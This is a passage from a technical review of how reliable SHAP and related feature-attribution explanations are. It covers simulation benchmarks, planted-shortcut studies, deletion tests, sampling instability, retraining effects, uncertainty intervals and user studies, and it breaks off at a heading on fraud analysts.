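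Their measure of strength is the correlation between two rankings of the features by mean absolute SHAP value, one for the trained model and one for the true rule. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Because both rankings use SHAP values, a high correlation shows that the model learned the rule well, but not that mean absolute SHAP value is a good definition of importance.

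The direction measure doesn't use Shapley values to define the correct answer, but it can give SHAP a low score even when the model is perfect. Suppose the true rule is $x_1x_2$, the features are independent with means 0 and 1 respectively, and the model learns the rule exactly. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is then $x_1(1+x_2)/2$. For a case with $x_2=-0.5$, raising $x_1$ by 1 lowers the true outcome by 0.5 but raises the SHAP value by 0.25, because marginal SHAP also averages over other cases, in which $x_2$ is positive on average. Some of the failures in the study could therefore come from the definition of SHAP and not from a badly trained model.

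On average, SHAP did well on both measures, and better than LIME at recovering direction. But it did much worse on some datasets, with the correlation between the rankings falling to about 0.5 on the worst ones. The direction scores may be somewhat too high, because Wang and colleagues averaged them over the five features that the explainer ranked highest, so an important feature that the explainer missed would not count.

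Correlation between features weakened the agreement most. Squared terms and interactions weakened it less, and the number of features hardly mattered. Each additional 5 percentage points of accuracy on the test set went with a rise of about 0.10 in SHAP's direction score. Wang and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. However, a model that has learned the true rule perfectly will still predict noisy outcomes badly, so the requirement should be accuracy close to the best that the data allow.

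For each dataset, one study compared the SHAP rankings of the ten best models, whose accuracies were all within three percentage points of one another. On average, a feature's highest and lowest ranks differed by about 10% of the number of features. But in one dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked first under one model and eleventh under another.

This disagreement was a useful warning, because across datasets, agreement between the ten models' SHAP rankings had a correlation of 0.79 with how well SHAP recovered the true ranking. Agreement between the models' predictions had a correlation of only 0.09 with it, so checking that several models give the same predictions can't replace comparing their explanations. Both kinds of agreement were only weakly correlated with how accurate SHAP's directions were, at 0.33 and 0.34. Averaging the ten models' explanations made the directions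 somewhat more accurate, but the bad cases remained.

An analyst can make this comparison on real data, where the true rule is unknown. Agreement isn't proof, though, since ten models can all rely on the same proxy if the real cause is missing from the data. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues more generally that accuracy tests compare the model's predictions with outcomes and faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model, but neither checks whether the model works the way the phenomenon does. Oh and Jin accept explanations as a source of hypotheses that need outside corroboration, and Wang and colleagues recommend the same use.

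### Independent and correlated features

A June 2026 post on Bank Underground, a blog for Bank of England staff, also discusses the effect of correlation. In *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino examine the assumption that features are independent, which several common explanation methods make implicitly. Some features are not independent. Loan amount and monthly repayment, for example, usually rise together. The post opens with the Apple Card in 2019, when women appeared to get lower credit limits than men with similar profiles although gender was not an input.

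Cickovic and Serafino simulated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, though mostly mildly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network on each dataset, and ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two other methods. They then compared the top ten features with the ranking by true coefficients, and repeated the experiment 500 times.

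With independent features, every method came close to a perfect ranking for all four models, and SHAP clearly recovered the planted effects. It worked because no feature could substitute for another, so an accurate model had to use the right ones. It also helped that the rule had no interactions to divide among features and that there was plenty of data.

With correlated features, the median rank agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. Some of the three most important features dropped out of the top ten, while features with little or no effect moved into it. A chart from a single analysis of one dataset is therefore not a reliable list of what drives the outcome.

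Cickovic and Serafino go further and conclude that the methods hide what drives the *model*. The experiment can't establish this, because it checks the explanations against the coefficients of the simulation, not the behaviour of the trained models. A random forest may have used a correlated substitute, in which case SHAP was right to rank the substitute highly.

The linear regression could have separated errors in training from errors in the explanation. One can find the first by comparing its estimated coefficients with the true ones, and the second by comparing the SHAP values with the estimated coefficients. With 50,000 rows, the estimates should be close to the truth unless the noise is very large or some features nearly duplicate others. If they are close, a poor SHAP ranking would need another cause, such as differences in the features' spreads, which affect mean absolute SHAP values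 but not coefficients. The post doesn't report these comparisons.

Both simulation studies found that correlation makes the explanations less accurate, but they differ on how much. Wang and colleagues kept the best model for each dataset and used Shapley values to define the correct ranking, whereas the Bank Underground experiment used four fixed kinds of model and compared SHAP with coefficients. These differences in method alone could account for the gap.

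### Planted shortcuts

When experimenters plant a shortcut in the training data, they can check that the model uses it instead of guessing what the model learned. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one experiment, a neural network estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray. The researchers added a hospital tag to the training images of children before puberty, so the network could get those right by detecting the tag. In other versions, the signal was a striped pattern or a blurred background.

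They checked the dependence by adding the signal to images that the network had assigned to other groups. If more than 85% of these images switched to the planted group, the network counted as relying on the shortcut. In a normal network, fewer than 10% had to switch for each of the signals.

These tests used Integrated Gradients and three methods based on a network's rates of change: Input Gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation. None of the four is a version of SHAP, so the results are indirect evidence about it.

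The methods highlighted the tag when an image contained it. On the hand X-rays, the similarity between the attribution map and an ideal map showing only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical images. But normal networks that ignored the tag still produced maps with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61, so a user could easily conclude wrongly that they relied on it. The score compares the visual structure of two whole images, which may also match where both are blank, so it doesn't measure the share of the attribution that fell on the tag.

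The methods could not reliably expose the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it. They also gave no clear warning of the tag when the explained images did not contain it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attributions can confirm a visible shortcut that a developer already suspects, but are not a dependable way to discover shortcuts.

Part of this difficulty is specific to images. In a table, the shortcut may be a column, and a SHAP chart lists every column. Suppose a model is $f=0.2x+0.6z$, where $z$ is 1 for patients from one hospital and 0 for the rest, and half of the background patients come from each group. Marginal SHAP gives $z$ either +0.3 or −0.3 for every patient, so a developer would see it even without having thought about hospitals. But if all the background data and the patients being explained come from the first hospital, $z$ gets exactly zero and the chart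 doesn't reveal the shortcut. The developer also has to recognise that the column is a shortcut, which is harder if its name sounds legitimate, such as "scan time".

Other researchers reached mixed conclusions about shortcuts. According to Adebayo and colleagues, earlier work by Zhou and colleagues also found attribution methods ineffective for signals that people can't see, and Bastings and colleagues found that success on text depended on the task, the signal and the dataset. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, by contrast, that some explanations may help to detect unknown shortcuts. Like the original study, it compares explanations of models that have the shortcut with explanations of models that don't, which a developer can't do with only a single suspect model.

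*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested six explainers, including SHAP, on models trained with planted shortcuts. The training methods used explanations to steer the models away from the shortcut. Models that became more robust did not always get more plausible explanations, and models with more plausible explanations did not always rely less on the shortcut. A more plausible SHAP chart is therefore not evidence that an attempt to remove a shortcut worked. Developers should check by testing the model on inputs where the shortcut is absent or misleading.

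### Deletion and insertion tests

Real models usually have no known correct explanation to compare against, so researchers score an explanation by changing the input and measuring the output. The deletion test replaces features with a neutral value, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest. A good ranking should make the output fall quickly, so a low average output over the steps counts as a good score. The insertion test starts with every feature at a neutral value and restores the real values in the same order, so a high average output is good.

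For example, a credit score might use three yes/no features, coded 1 and 0, and give 4 points for receiving a salary, 2 for being employed and 3 for having savings. An applicant who meets all three conditions scores 9. Explanation A ranks salary first, then savings, then employment, while Explanation B swaps the first two.

With 0 as the neutral value, deletion under A lowers the score from 9 to 5, 2 and 0, an average of 4.00. Under B, the score falls from 9 to 6, 2 and 0, an average of 4.25. Insertion gives 0, 4, 7 and 9 under A, an average of 5.00, and 0, 3, 7 and 9 under B, an average of 4.75. A does better on both tests, which is the correct result because salary is worth more than savings in this formula.

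Suppose the neutral value is instead the population average, and that 80% of applicants have a salary, 80% are employed and 20% have savings. Replacing salary with 0.8 lowers the score by only 0.8 points, while replacing savings with 0.2 lowers it by 2.4, so B now wins the deletion test.

Inputs that never occur can also reverse the result. Suppose employment and salary agree for every real applicant, and the model now adds 5 points when they disagree. Every real applicant's score stays the same, but deleting salary alone creates an applicant who is employed without a salary, and the score rises from 9 to 10.

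| Model and neutral value | Average output in deletion, A | Average output in deletion, B | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 0 | 4.00 | 4.25 | A |
| Original model, population average | 7.10 | 6.70 | B |
| Model with the extra 5 points, 0 | 6.50 | 5.50 | B |

In the first two rows, the winner is the explanation that SHAP would give with the same neutral values. Shapley values with a baseline of 0 are 4 for salary, 3 for savings and 2 for employment, which matches A's order. Marginal SHAP gives 0.8, 2.4 and 0.4, which matches B's. For any additive model, ranking features by how much the output falls when each is set to its neutral value produces the lowest possible deletion score. Using the same neutral values for SHAP and for the test therefore guarantees that SHAP gets the best score on such a model.

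The last row shows that exact Shapley values can also score worse on the deletion test. The extra 5 points appear when either salary or employment is added and disappear when the other is added, so they average out and the Shapley values with a baseline of 0 are still 4, 3 and 2. But the deletion test uses only one order, and in that order the extra points worsen A's score.

A related score, called infidelity, has the same dependence on the experimenter's choices. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives its definition, with $\phi$ for the attributions and $I$ for the amount by which the experimenter reduces the input:

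$$\text{infidelity}=E\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The term $\phi^{\top}I$ multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature and sums the results to predict how far the output will fall. The score is the average squared error of that prediction. The best attribution can depend on the size of the change, even for the same model and case. In the model $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$ from the previous section, with $x=1$, reducing $x$ by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.01, so the best attribution is 0.1. Reducing $x$ by 1 lowers the output by 1, so the best attribution is 1.

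These scores are still useful when the changes could happen in practice, such as when a sensor fails and reports zero. A good score does not by itself show that an explanation helps people.

### A protocol that combines stability and fidelity

In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) built a deletion test into a protocol for auditing explanations. They tried it on 253 malnutrition records from Madagascar, with 83 features and four levels of severity. Their three original models all had a test AUC above 0.99. They report that such accurate models can still have uninformative explanations, and that fidelity scores stop working when a model is overfitted (has memorised its training data).

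Their evidence for uninformative explanations is that TreeSHAP assigned zero to every feature for some records that XGBoost classified with near certainty. Completeness rules out their interpretation, which is that no feature matters because the model has already settled on an answer. If all the attributions are zero, the prediction equals the average prediction, and a confident choice among four classes should normally differ from the average. The zeros more likely come from a fault in the calculation, or from explaining an output that hardly varies, such as the score for the mildest class, which had only three records.

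The protocol also gives these empty explanations high scores for robustness, which it measures by adding a little noise to a record and checking whether the attributions change. To avoid dividing by zero, Ralinirina and colleagues add a tiny constant to each attribution, which turns a list of zeros into a list of equal shares. An explanation that is all zeros before and after the noise therefore gets a perfect robustness score. SHAP's robustness for XGBoost was 0.978, the highest in the study.

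For fidelity, they replaced the top-ranked features with their means and computed

$$F_k=1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x_{\setminus F_k})|}{|f(x)|+\epsilon}$$

where $x_{\setminus F_k}$ is the record with its top $k$ features replaced and $\epsilon$ is a very small number. They describe a score near 1 as a sign that replacing the features noticeably shifts the prediction. The formula gives the reverse, because $F_k$ is 1 when the prediction doesn't change at all. For the neural network, replacing LIME's top three features gave 0.984, a change of under 2%, and replacing SHAP's top three gave 0.839, a change of about 16%. SHAP therefore found more influential features, but the combined "Trust Score" ranks LIME higher, at 0.812 against 0.729.

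Ralinirina and colleagues found that XGBoost scored 0.620 whether they replaced SHAP's top three features or 82 of the 83. They attribute this to overconfidence caused by overfitting. The model may instead use only a few features, which SHAP correctly ranked at the top, so replacing the rest changed nothing. They could have distinguished these explanations by replacing the three lowest-ranked features instead, since a good ranking would leave the prediction almost unchanged.

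## Whether the same analysis gives the same explanation twice

A deletion test evaluates one explanation, but running the same analysis again may produce a different one. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant to whom a neural network assigned a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk. In one run, KernelSHAP ranked the loan amount, existing credits and loan duration highest. In another run with the same network and applicant, it ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest. A reader who saw only one of these rankings would have no reason to doubt it.

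### How the software computes the values

KernelSHAP turns the Shapley formula into a regression problem. It records which features each coalition contains and what the coalition's value is, then fits a linear model that predicts the value from the features. The fitted coefficients are the attributions. As *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains, the fit must match the empty and full coalitions exactly, which ensures completeness. For every other coalition $S$, the regression minimises the squared error with the weight

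$$w(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

where $n$ is the number of features. With ten features, a coalition of one feature has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. If the regression includes every coalition, these weights make its coefficients equal to the Shapley values.

For example, the earlier model $f(a,b)=10+4a+2b+6ab$ outputs 10 with no features known, 14 with $a$, 12 with $b$ and 22 with both, so the attributions must add up to 12. Coefficients of 4 for $a$ and 2 for $b$ would match the two single-feature coalitions, but they add up to only 6. The best fit that adds up to 12 raises each coefficient by 3, which gives the Shapley values, 7 and 5.

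With many features, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a random sample of coalitions. According to Lee and colleagues, it includes all coalitions of a given size when its budget allows. If the budget in the small example allows only one of the two single-feature coalitions, the regression fits that coalition exactly, and the software reports 4 and 8 if it draws $a$, or 10 and 2 if it draws $b$. The feature with the larger value changes, but both pairs add up to 12, so checking completeness would not reveal the error.

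This error comes from the interaction. Without it, as in the model $10+7a+5b$, either coalition alone would give the right answer. *Shapley Values* (2025) states more generally that if each feature adds the same amount to every coalition, the estimate is exact once the sample contains enough different coalitions. For models with interactions, one remedy is to draw coalitions in pairs, matching each coalition $S$ with the coalition of all the other features. *shapr* (2025) reports that pairing greatly reduces the variance. In the small example, pairing would put both single-feature coalitions into the sample and remove the error. Another method, which *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) calls the most straightforward, draws random orders of the features and averages each feature's marginal contributions. Its results also vary between draws.

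TreeSHAP avoids sampling coalitions for models built from decision trees. Each case ends at one of the tree's leaves, which holds a number. Suppose one leaf gives 12 points to applicants who earn over €30,000 and have no late payments, and every other leaf gives 0. The applicant being explained meets both conditions, and a background applicant meets neither. A mixture of the two reaches the 12-point leaf only if both features come from the applicant being explained. Whichever feature is added second therefore adds all 12 points, so each feature gets 6 when averaged over the two orders. If another background applicant has a low income but no late payments, reaching the leaf depends only on income, so income gets all 12. Averaged over these two background applicants, income gets 9 and late payments get 3.

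The same reasoning works for a leaf with any number of conditions. Let $p$ be the number of features whose conditions only the explained case meets, and $q$ the number whose conditions only the background case meets. A mixture reaches the leaf when the coalition contains all $p$ of the former and none of the latter, provided that every other condition is one that both cases meet. Counting the orders in which each feature makes the difference gives

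$$\text{share of each of the } p \text{ features}=\frac{(p-1)!\,q!}{(p+q)!},\qquad \text{share of each of the } q \text{ features}=-\frac{p!\,(q-1)!}{(p+q)!}$$

of the leaf's value. Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, prove an equivalent formula and report that it gives the same values as TreeSHAP. Adding up the shares over all leaves, trees and background cases gives exact marginal values without listing any coalitions.

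The values are exact only for the background cases the analyst supplied. In the credit model that adds 2 points per thousand euros of income, suppose incomes have a standard deviation of €20,000. The mean income of 100 randomly chosen background applicants then has a standard error of €2,000, so the attribution for income typically varies by about 4 points from one sample to the next. With 1,600 background applicants, it varies by about 1 point.

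Retraining the model can change an explanation too, even if the software computes every value exactly.

| What changes between runs | What a different explanation means | Does more computing help? |
|---|---|---|
| The sampled coalitions | The software made a different numerical error | Yes, and the error disappears if it uses every coalition |
| The background sample | The software compared the case with a different group | Yes, and the variation disappears if it uses the whole background dataset |
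| The trained model | The new model may use the features differently | No, because both explanations may be correct |

Setting a random seed makes the software repeat its random choices. This helps other people reproduce a chart, but the chart still contains any error those choices introduced.

### Five runs on the same model

In earlier work, Krishna and colleagues used the term "disagreement problem" for differences between explanation methods and, according to Hwang and colleagues, measured how far methods differ on the same model and case. Such differences need not be errors. For the earlier model $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$ at $x=1$, SHAP correctly gives +2 for the difference between the model's output and its baseline, while a method based on the slope correctly gives 0 because the curve is flat at that point. A difference between two runs of one method on one model is harder to justify.

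To measure such differences, Hwang and colleagues trained five types of model on each of four datasets, which had 392 to 45,960 cases and 8 to 16 features. The models were a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost, a standard neural network and an FT-Transformer, which is a neural network designed for tables. They computed each explanation five times, using a different sample of 100 background rows each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs. Official SHAP tutorials commonly use the same number of rows.

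The largest changes were on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset with ten features for each of 45,000 borrowers, some of whom fell seriously behind on their debts. With random background samples, the FT-Transformer's leading feature differed in 42.9% of run pairs. For 67.7% of the 9,000 test cases, the five runs did not all put the same feature first. Choosing the background rows with CTE, which looks for a representative subset, lowered the share of differing pairs only to 32.0%. KernelSHAP could evaluate up to 1,024 coalitions, enough to cover every coalition of ten features, so the differences on this dataset probably come from the background rows.

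Hwang and colleagues nevertheless found that the distance between the lists of attributions (the square root of the summed squared differences) exceeded a threshold for random disagreement in 0% of run pairs, after rounding. But the threshold was lenient for this dataset, because it assumed that the absolute attributions for a case total 0.4. By their formula, the lowest threshold for ten features is about 0.125. Only 6.7% of these borrowers fell seriously behind, so if the average prediction is close to that rate, the attributions for someone with a predicted risk of 3% add up to about −0.04. The order of attributions in explanations that small can change completely while the distance between them stays below 0.125.

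The ranking test was much stricter, because two runs counted as different if even one of their top three features differed. For the FT-Transformer, 49% of run pairs differed on Give Me Some Credit, and 24% to 30% on the other datasets. Some of these changes may be trivial. If two attributions are 0.021 and 0.020, a reader learns almost nothing about the model from their order, and Hwang and colleagues did not measure how close the competing features were in individual explanations. Showing each value with its range over several runs would reveal such near-ties. Even so, a near-tie may change the reasons a lender gives when it must name the main reasons for a refusal.

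For the loan applicant in the opening example, the attribution for existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084 over five runs, and its rank ranged from second to eleventh, so this was not a case of near-ties. No feature was in the top three in at least four of the five runs. But this applicant was unusual. For the median applicant in the same dataset, German Credit, three features met that standard. Across that dataset, the leading feature differed in only 4.4% of the FT-Transformer's run pairs.

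Increasing the number of background rows helps separate the causes. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of run pairs with different top-three features fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, a medical dataset with eight features, it fell to zero when the software used all 313 training rows and all 256 coalitions, which removed all random sampling. On German Credit, which has 16 features and therefore 65,536 coalitions, 9% to 13% of pairs still differed for the neural networks even with all 790 training rows, probably because the software still sampled the coalitions.

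Repeated runs can disagree more when there are more features. On a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, the top feature differed in 34% to 38% of run pairs, and the top three differed in about 80%. KernelSHAP still used only 1,024 coalitions and kept ten features in each explanation.

People use so few background rows because the computation is slow. Explaining the 9,000 borrowers once, with 100 rows, took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. If the time grows in proportion to the number of rows, 1,600 rows would take 16 days. But that is less than three minutes per borrower, so a lender could use 1,600 rows to explain a single refusal.

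### Stable explanations that are wrong, and confident predictions

Analysts can reduce the variation by summarising the background with K-Means, which groups similar cases and represents each group by its centre. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations with 100 such centres hardly changed between runs. Hwang and colleagues then compared them with explanations that used all 36,000 training rows as background. For the decision tree, the top three features differed from those in the full-background explanations in 89% of comparisons when the background was K-Means centres, and in 6% when it was random rows.

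Using group centres discards the variation within each group, which probably explains much of this gap. Suppose a feature in one group is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and the model returns its square. The average output is 2/3, but the output at the group's centre is 0. K-Means therefore changes the value function, as any change of background does. The resulting explanations are consistent, but they may not be for the value function the analyst intended.

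The decision tree provides cleaner evidence here than the neural networks. For the FT-Transformer, the attributions in the sampled and reference runs sometimes implied predictions for the same borrower that differed by as much as 0.216, so something besides the background must have differed between those runs.

Hwang and colleagues found that explanations were generally less stable for uncertain predictions (probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6) than for confident ones (at least 0.9 or at most 0.1). On Give Me Some Credit, however, confident predictions sometimes had the less stable explanations, so a confident prediction is not enough reason to trust a single SHAP run. A predicted risk of 3% counts as confident, but it is so close to the average that there is little difference to divide among the features, and small fluctuations can reorder them. The researchers suggest that this may be the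 cause but did not test it.

### Retraining the model

Hwang and colleagues also varied the training seed while keeping the explainer's settings fixed. On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning the explainer did, while on the two large ones the explainer caused more of the variation. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* cites earlier research that likewise found that explanations of similarly accurate models become more consistent with more training data.

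In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) examined how retraining affects global feature rankings. Using data on 5,964 shipments of health supplies, they trained six models to predict whether a shipment went by air or by land and sea, and explained each model after each of twenty retrainings. To compare two top-five lists, they divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one, so lists that share four features score 0.67. The average score was 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for a random forest, but only 0.38 for one of the neural networks.

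Which model has the most stable feature ranking depends on how much of the ranking one compares. Over all 47 features, the linear model's ranking was the most stable, because in the tree models the order of features with almost no importance kept changing between repetitions. Each repetition used new training and test cases, new background centres and new coalitions, so the scores reflect the combined effect of all these changes.

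Switching to a different kind of model changed the lists more. The average overlap between the models' top-five lists was 0.44, although their accuracies were all between 83.3% and 86.8%. The explanations gave much of the credit to the destination country for the linear model and the smaller neural networks, and to the shipment's quantity, price and weight for the tree models. Balfaqih and Arief argue that the models really do differ. Replacing each model's top five features with their averages moved its predictions by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 for random features. This is good evidence that the models use the features on their lists, although replacing another set of five might have moved the predictions nearly as much.

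*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) proposes that retraining a gradient-boosted model changes the ranking of correlated features because the method builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. If two features contain nearly the same information, whichever one the first tree uses removes much of the error that the other could have corrected. A small change in training can therefore decide which feature gets most of the credit. A random forest builds its trees independently, so such early advantages tend to average out.

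### A short proof about correlated features

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear. A ranking is faithful if it orders features by their attributions in a given model, stable if it is the same for every model that training could produce, and complete if it places one feature of every pair above the other. This sense of "complete" differs from the completeness of SHAP values.

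The proof is short. Suppose training can produce one model in which income has a larger attribution than the debt ratio, and another in which the debt ratio has the larger attribution. A complete ranking must put one of these features above the other, say income above the debt ratio. If the ranking is stable, it keeps that order for the second model, so it is not faithful to that model.

The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from its assumption, since no single order can describe two models that rank features in opposite orders. Collinearity makes such opposite rankings likely. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in any model gives another model that is just as accurate. Real features are rarely interchangeable, and if one is clearly more useful, every good model may rank it higher. One can also reject the demand for stability, since an explanation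 ought to change when the model does. Caraker and colleagues agree that SHAP correctly computes the values for each model, but they criticize conclusions drawn from only one model.

How often rankings change therefore has to be measured. Two retrained models will disagree about the order of two features 50% of the time if each feature leads in half of the models, but only 18% of the time if one leads in 90% of them. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable attributions in 68% of them, which they consider a conservative figure. The problem is therefore common, but this figure does not measure how many pairs of features changed order or whether the important ones did. In their simulation with a correlation of 0.9, correlated pairs changed order 18.7% of the time, far below the 50% implied by the coin flip that the paper's abstract describes.

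They also checked 305 theorems and lemmas with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. This shows that the results follow from the axioms, but not that the axioms hold for trained models. For example, one verified result is that, in gradient boosting, the feature used first has $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the attribution of its partner, where $\rho$ is their correlation. The derivation assumes that attributions are proportional to how often the trees split on each feature. For a correlation of 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.26, but the ratio of splits in trained XGBoost models was between 1.30 and 2.49, depending on tree depth. The short proof above does not need these axioms.

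### Averaging over 25 models

Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models and averaging each feature's mean absolute SHAP value across them. They say in their summary that this reduces how often features change order to below 1%, but their results are weaker. In the simulation, averaging reduced the rate from 16–19% to 3–4%. For the least stable pair of features in a breast cancer dataset, the rate was still 29.8% with 25 models. They report no changes with 50 models, although by their formula about 120 are needed to bring this pair's error rate down to 5%.

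Repeating the explanation of one model does not have the same effect. When Caraker and colleagues recomputed SHAP values on resampled data without retraining, the rate of changes stayed at about 16% to 19%, because repeated explanations of one model cannot show what another model would have learned.

Anyone who tries the method should check that the 25 models differ. The paper's code example changes only the random seed of an XGBoost model with default settings. With those settings, XGBoost normally uses every row and feature for each tree, so the seed makes no difference. To get different models, the user has to turn on random sampling of rows or features, or train each model on a different sample of the data.

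An average over retrained models also does not explain the model in use. Suppose a lender's model uses income and ignores the debt ratio, while half of the retrained models do the opposite. The average gives both features equal importance, but changing an applicant's debt ratio would not change this lender's decision. Caraker and colleagues accept that averaging describes what a class of models tends to learn. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend reporting that model's own values, with a warning.

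A lender could avoid the mismatch by making decisions with the average prediction of all 25 models. Shapley values are additive across models, so the average of the models' signed marginal SHAP values, computed with the same background data, would then explain each decision exactly. The proposed method averages absolute values, so it doesn't give this explanation. A lender that keeps one model can still learn from retraining it a few times. If income ranks above the debt ratio in three of five models and below it in the other two, the lender shouldn't claim that the data establish which matters more.

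### Uncertainty intervals

Some researchers have attached uncertainty intervals to SHAP values. Spadaccini and colleagues point out that most of these intervals cover only the error in estimating the values for one fixed model. The intervals can be very narrow even if retraining the model changes the values.

RuleSHAP accounts for uncertainty about the model, but the analyst has to use a new kind of model. It takes yes/no rules from a random forest, such as "age over 52 and female", and combines them with ordinary linear terms in a Bayesian regression. The regression produces thousands of plausible sets of coefficients instead of one. RuleSHAP computes the marginal Shapley values for each set and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the values. It builds the rules from partly simulated outcomes, because rules chosen to fit the recorded outcomes would look too certain when tested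 on those same outcomes.

Spadaccini and colleagues tested RuleSHAP on simulated data in which about 80% of the variation in the outcome was noise. It falsely reported effects less often than two other Bayesian methods and detected real effects more often. With small samples, however, it missed a purely curved effect that the other methods partly recovered. The researchers counted how often the intervals excluded zero, but left to future work a thorough study of whether the intervals contain the true value 95% of the time.

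The researchers also applied RuleSHAP to health data from Amsterdam, to which they added four columns of random noise. None of the four had an interval that excluded zero. Among the real features, the model associated smoking with lower blood pressure, which the researchers say may be due to a measurement error specific to smokers. RC Trust's *Making shapley values useful for scientific inference*, a news item about Fokkema's September 2026 keynote on RuleSHAP, says that the method makes it possible to draw scientific conclusions from Shapley values. An interval helps to separate an association from noise, but causal claims need separate evidence.

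RuleSHAP is also slow. Fitting one model on a computing cluster took about 40 minutes on data from 300 people and almost five days on data from 5,000, although shorter runs would often be enough. A hospital or bank that already has an XGBoost model cannot use RuleSHAP to put intervals on that model's explanations.

### A reliability index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a single measure, the Explanation Reliability Index, for several kinds of stability. An explanation should change little when someone adds slight noise to the input, includes a redundant feature, updates the model or collects data under slightly different conditions. A further version compares explanations at successive points in time. For each kind of change, $\Delta(x)$ is the average distance between the original explanation and the new ones, and the index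 is

$$\text{ERI}(x)=\frac{1}{1+\Delta(x)}$$

A value of 1 means that the explanation did not change. Other values are hard to compare unless users agree on how to measure distance. For example, if the attributions are probabilities and the average distance is 0.05, the index is 0.95, but in percentage points the same distance is 5 and the index is 0.17.

An explanation that never changes gets a perfect score for stability under noise and model updates, even if it is uninformative. The robustness score of Ralinirina and colleagues has the same limitation. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that the index complements tests of faithfulness rather than replacing them. They report that SHAP and gradient-based methods were often unstable, while measures of statistical dependence such as mutual information scored higher. But mutual information describes a whole dataset, not individual cases, so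 it is naturally less sensitive to changes in a single case.

Sometimes an accurate explanation has to be unstable. If a decision tree gives 0 points to incomes below €50,000 and 10 points to incomes above, the attribution for income must jump at €50,000. An explainer that smoothed out the jump would score better on stability near the threshold, but an applicant who earns €49,900 couldn't tell from the explanation that another €200 would change the result.

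## Studies of people who work with the explanations

Even a correct and stable explanation is useful to a lender, doctor or fraud analyst only if that person understands it and makes better decisions because of it. Researchers have to test understanding and decisions separately, because someone can read a chart correctly and still make the same decision as before, or a worse one.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched eleven data scientists examine a model that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP charts of a boosted-tree model, and six used InterpretML, which plots a separate curve for each feature of an additive model. The participants all had a tutorial but did not know that the researchers had planted typical faults in the data.

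To create one fault, the researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the predictions jump at 38. When they asked about the relationship between age and income, only four of the eleven participants noticed the problem. Three noticed that two features recorded the same information about education, which can split the importance between them and make each look minor. Only one noticed that three job categories were different names for the same thing. Ten saw that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, which they could tell with little help from a chart.

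These counts combine the two tools, and nobody looked for the faults without a tool, so we can't tell from them whether the charts helped or hindered the participants. Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many leaned towards deploying a model even after noticing something suspicious. This happened even with manipulated explanations that made no sense, though less often among experienced people.

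Clinicians did much better at a simpler task. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) showed 30 clinicians, half of them nurses, the output of a sepsis test for real patients. Each clinician interpreted marginal SHAP values in eight assessments, and together they got 235 of the 240 right. All 30 preferred the display with SHAP values to the one without.

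In all 240 assessments, including the five in which they misread the SHAP values, the clinicians also said that the values improved their understanding of how the algorithm produced its result. Marginal SHAP values don't reveal that process, so these answers are better evidence that the clinicians felt they understood it than that they did. The main outcomes were correct reading and self-reported understanding, and neither shows whether clinicians would diagnose sepsis more accurately with SHAP values.

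*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) reports that adding explanations to a model's output did not significantly change clinicians' satisfaction, trust or sense of understanding. These are attitudes to the tool, although the paper presents the result as a finding about decision-making.

### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

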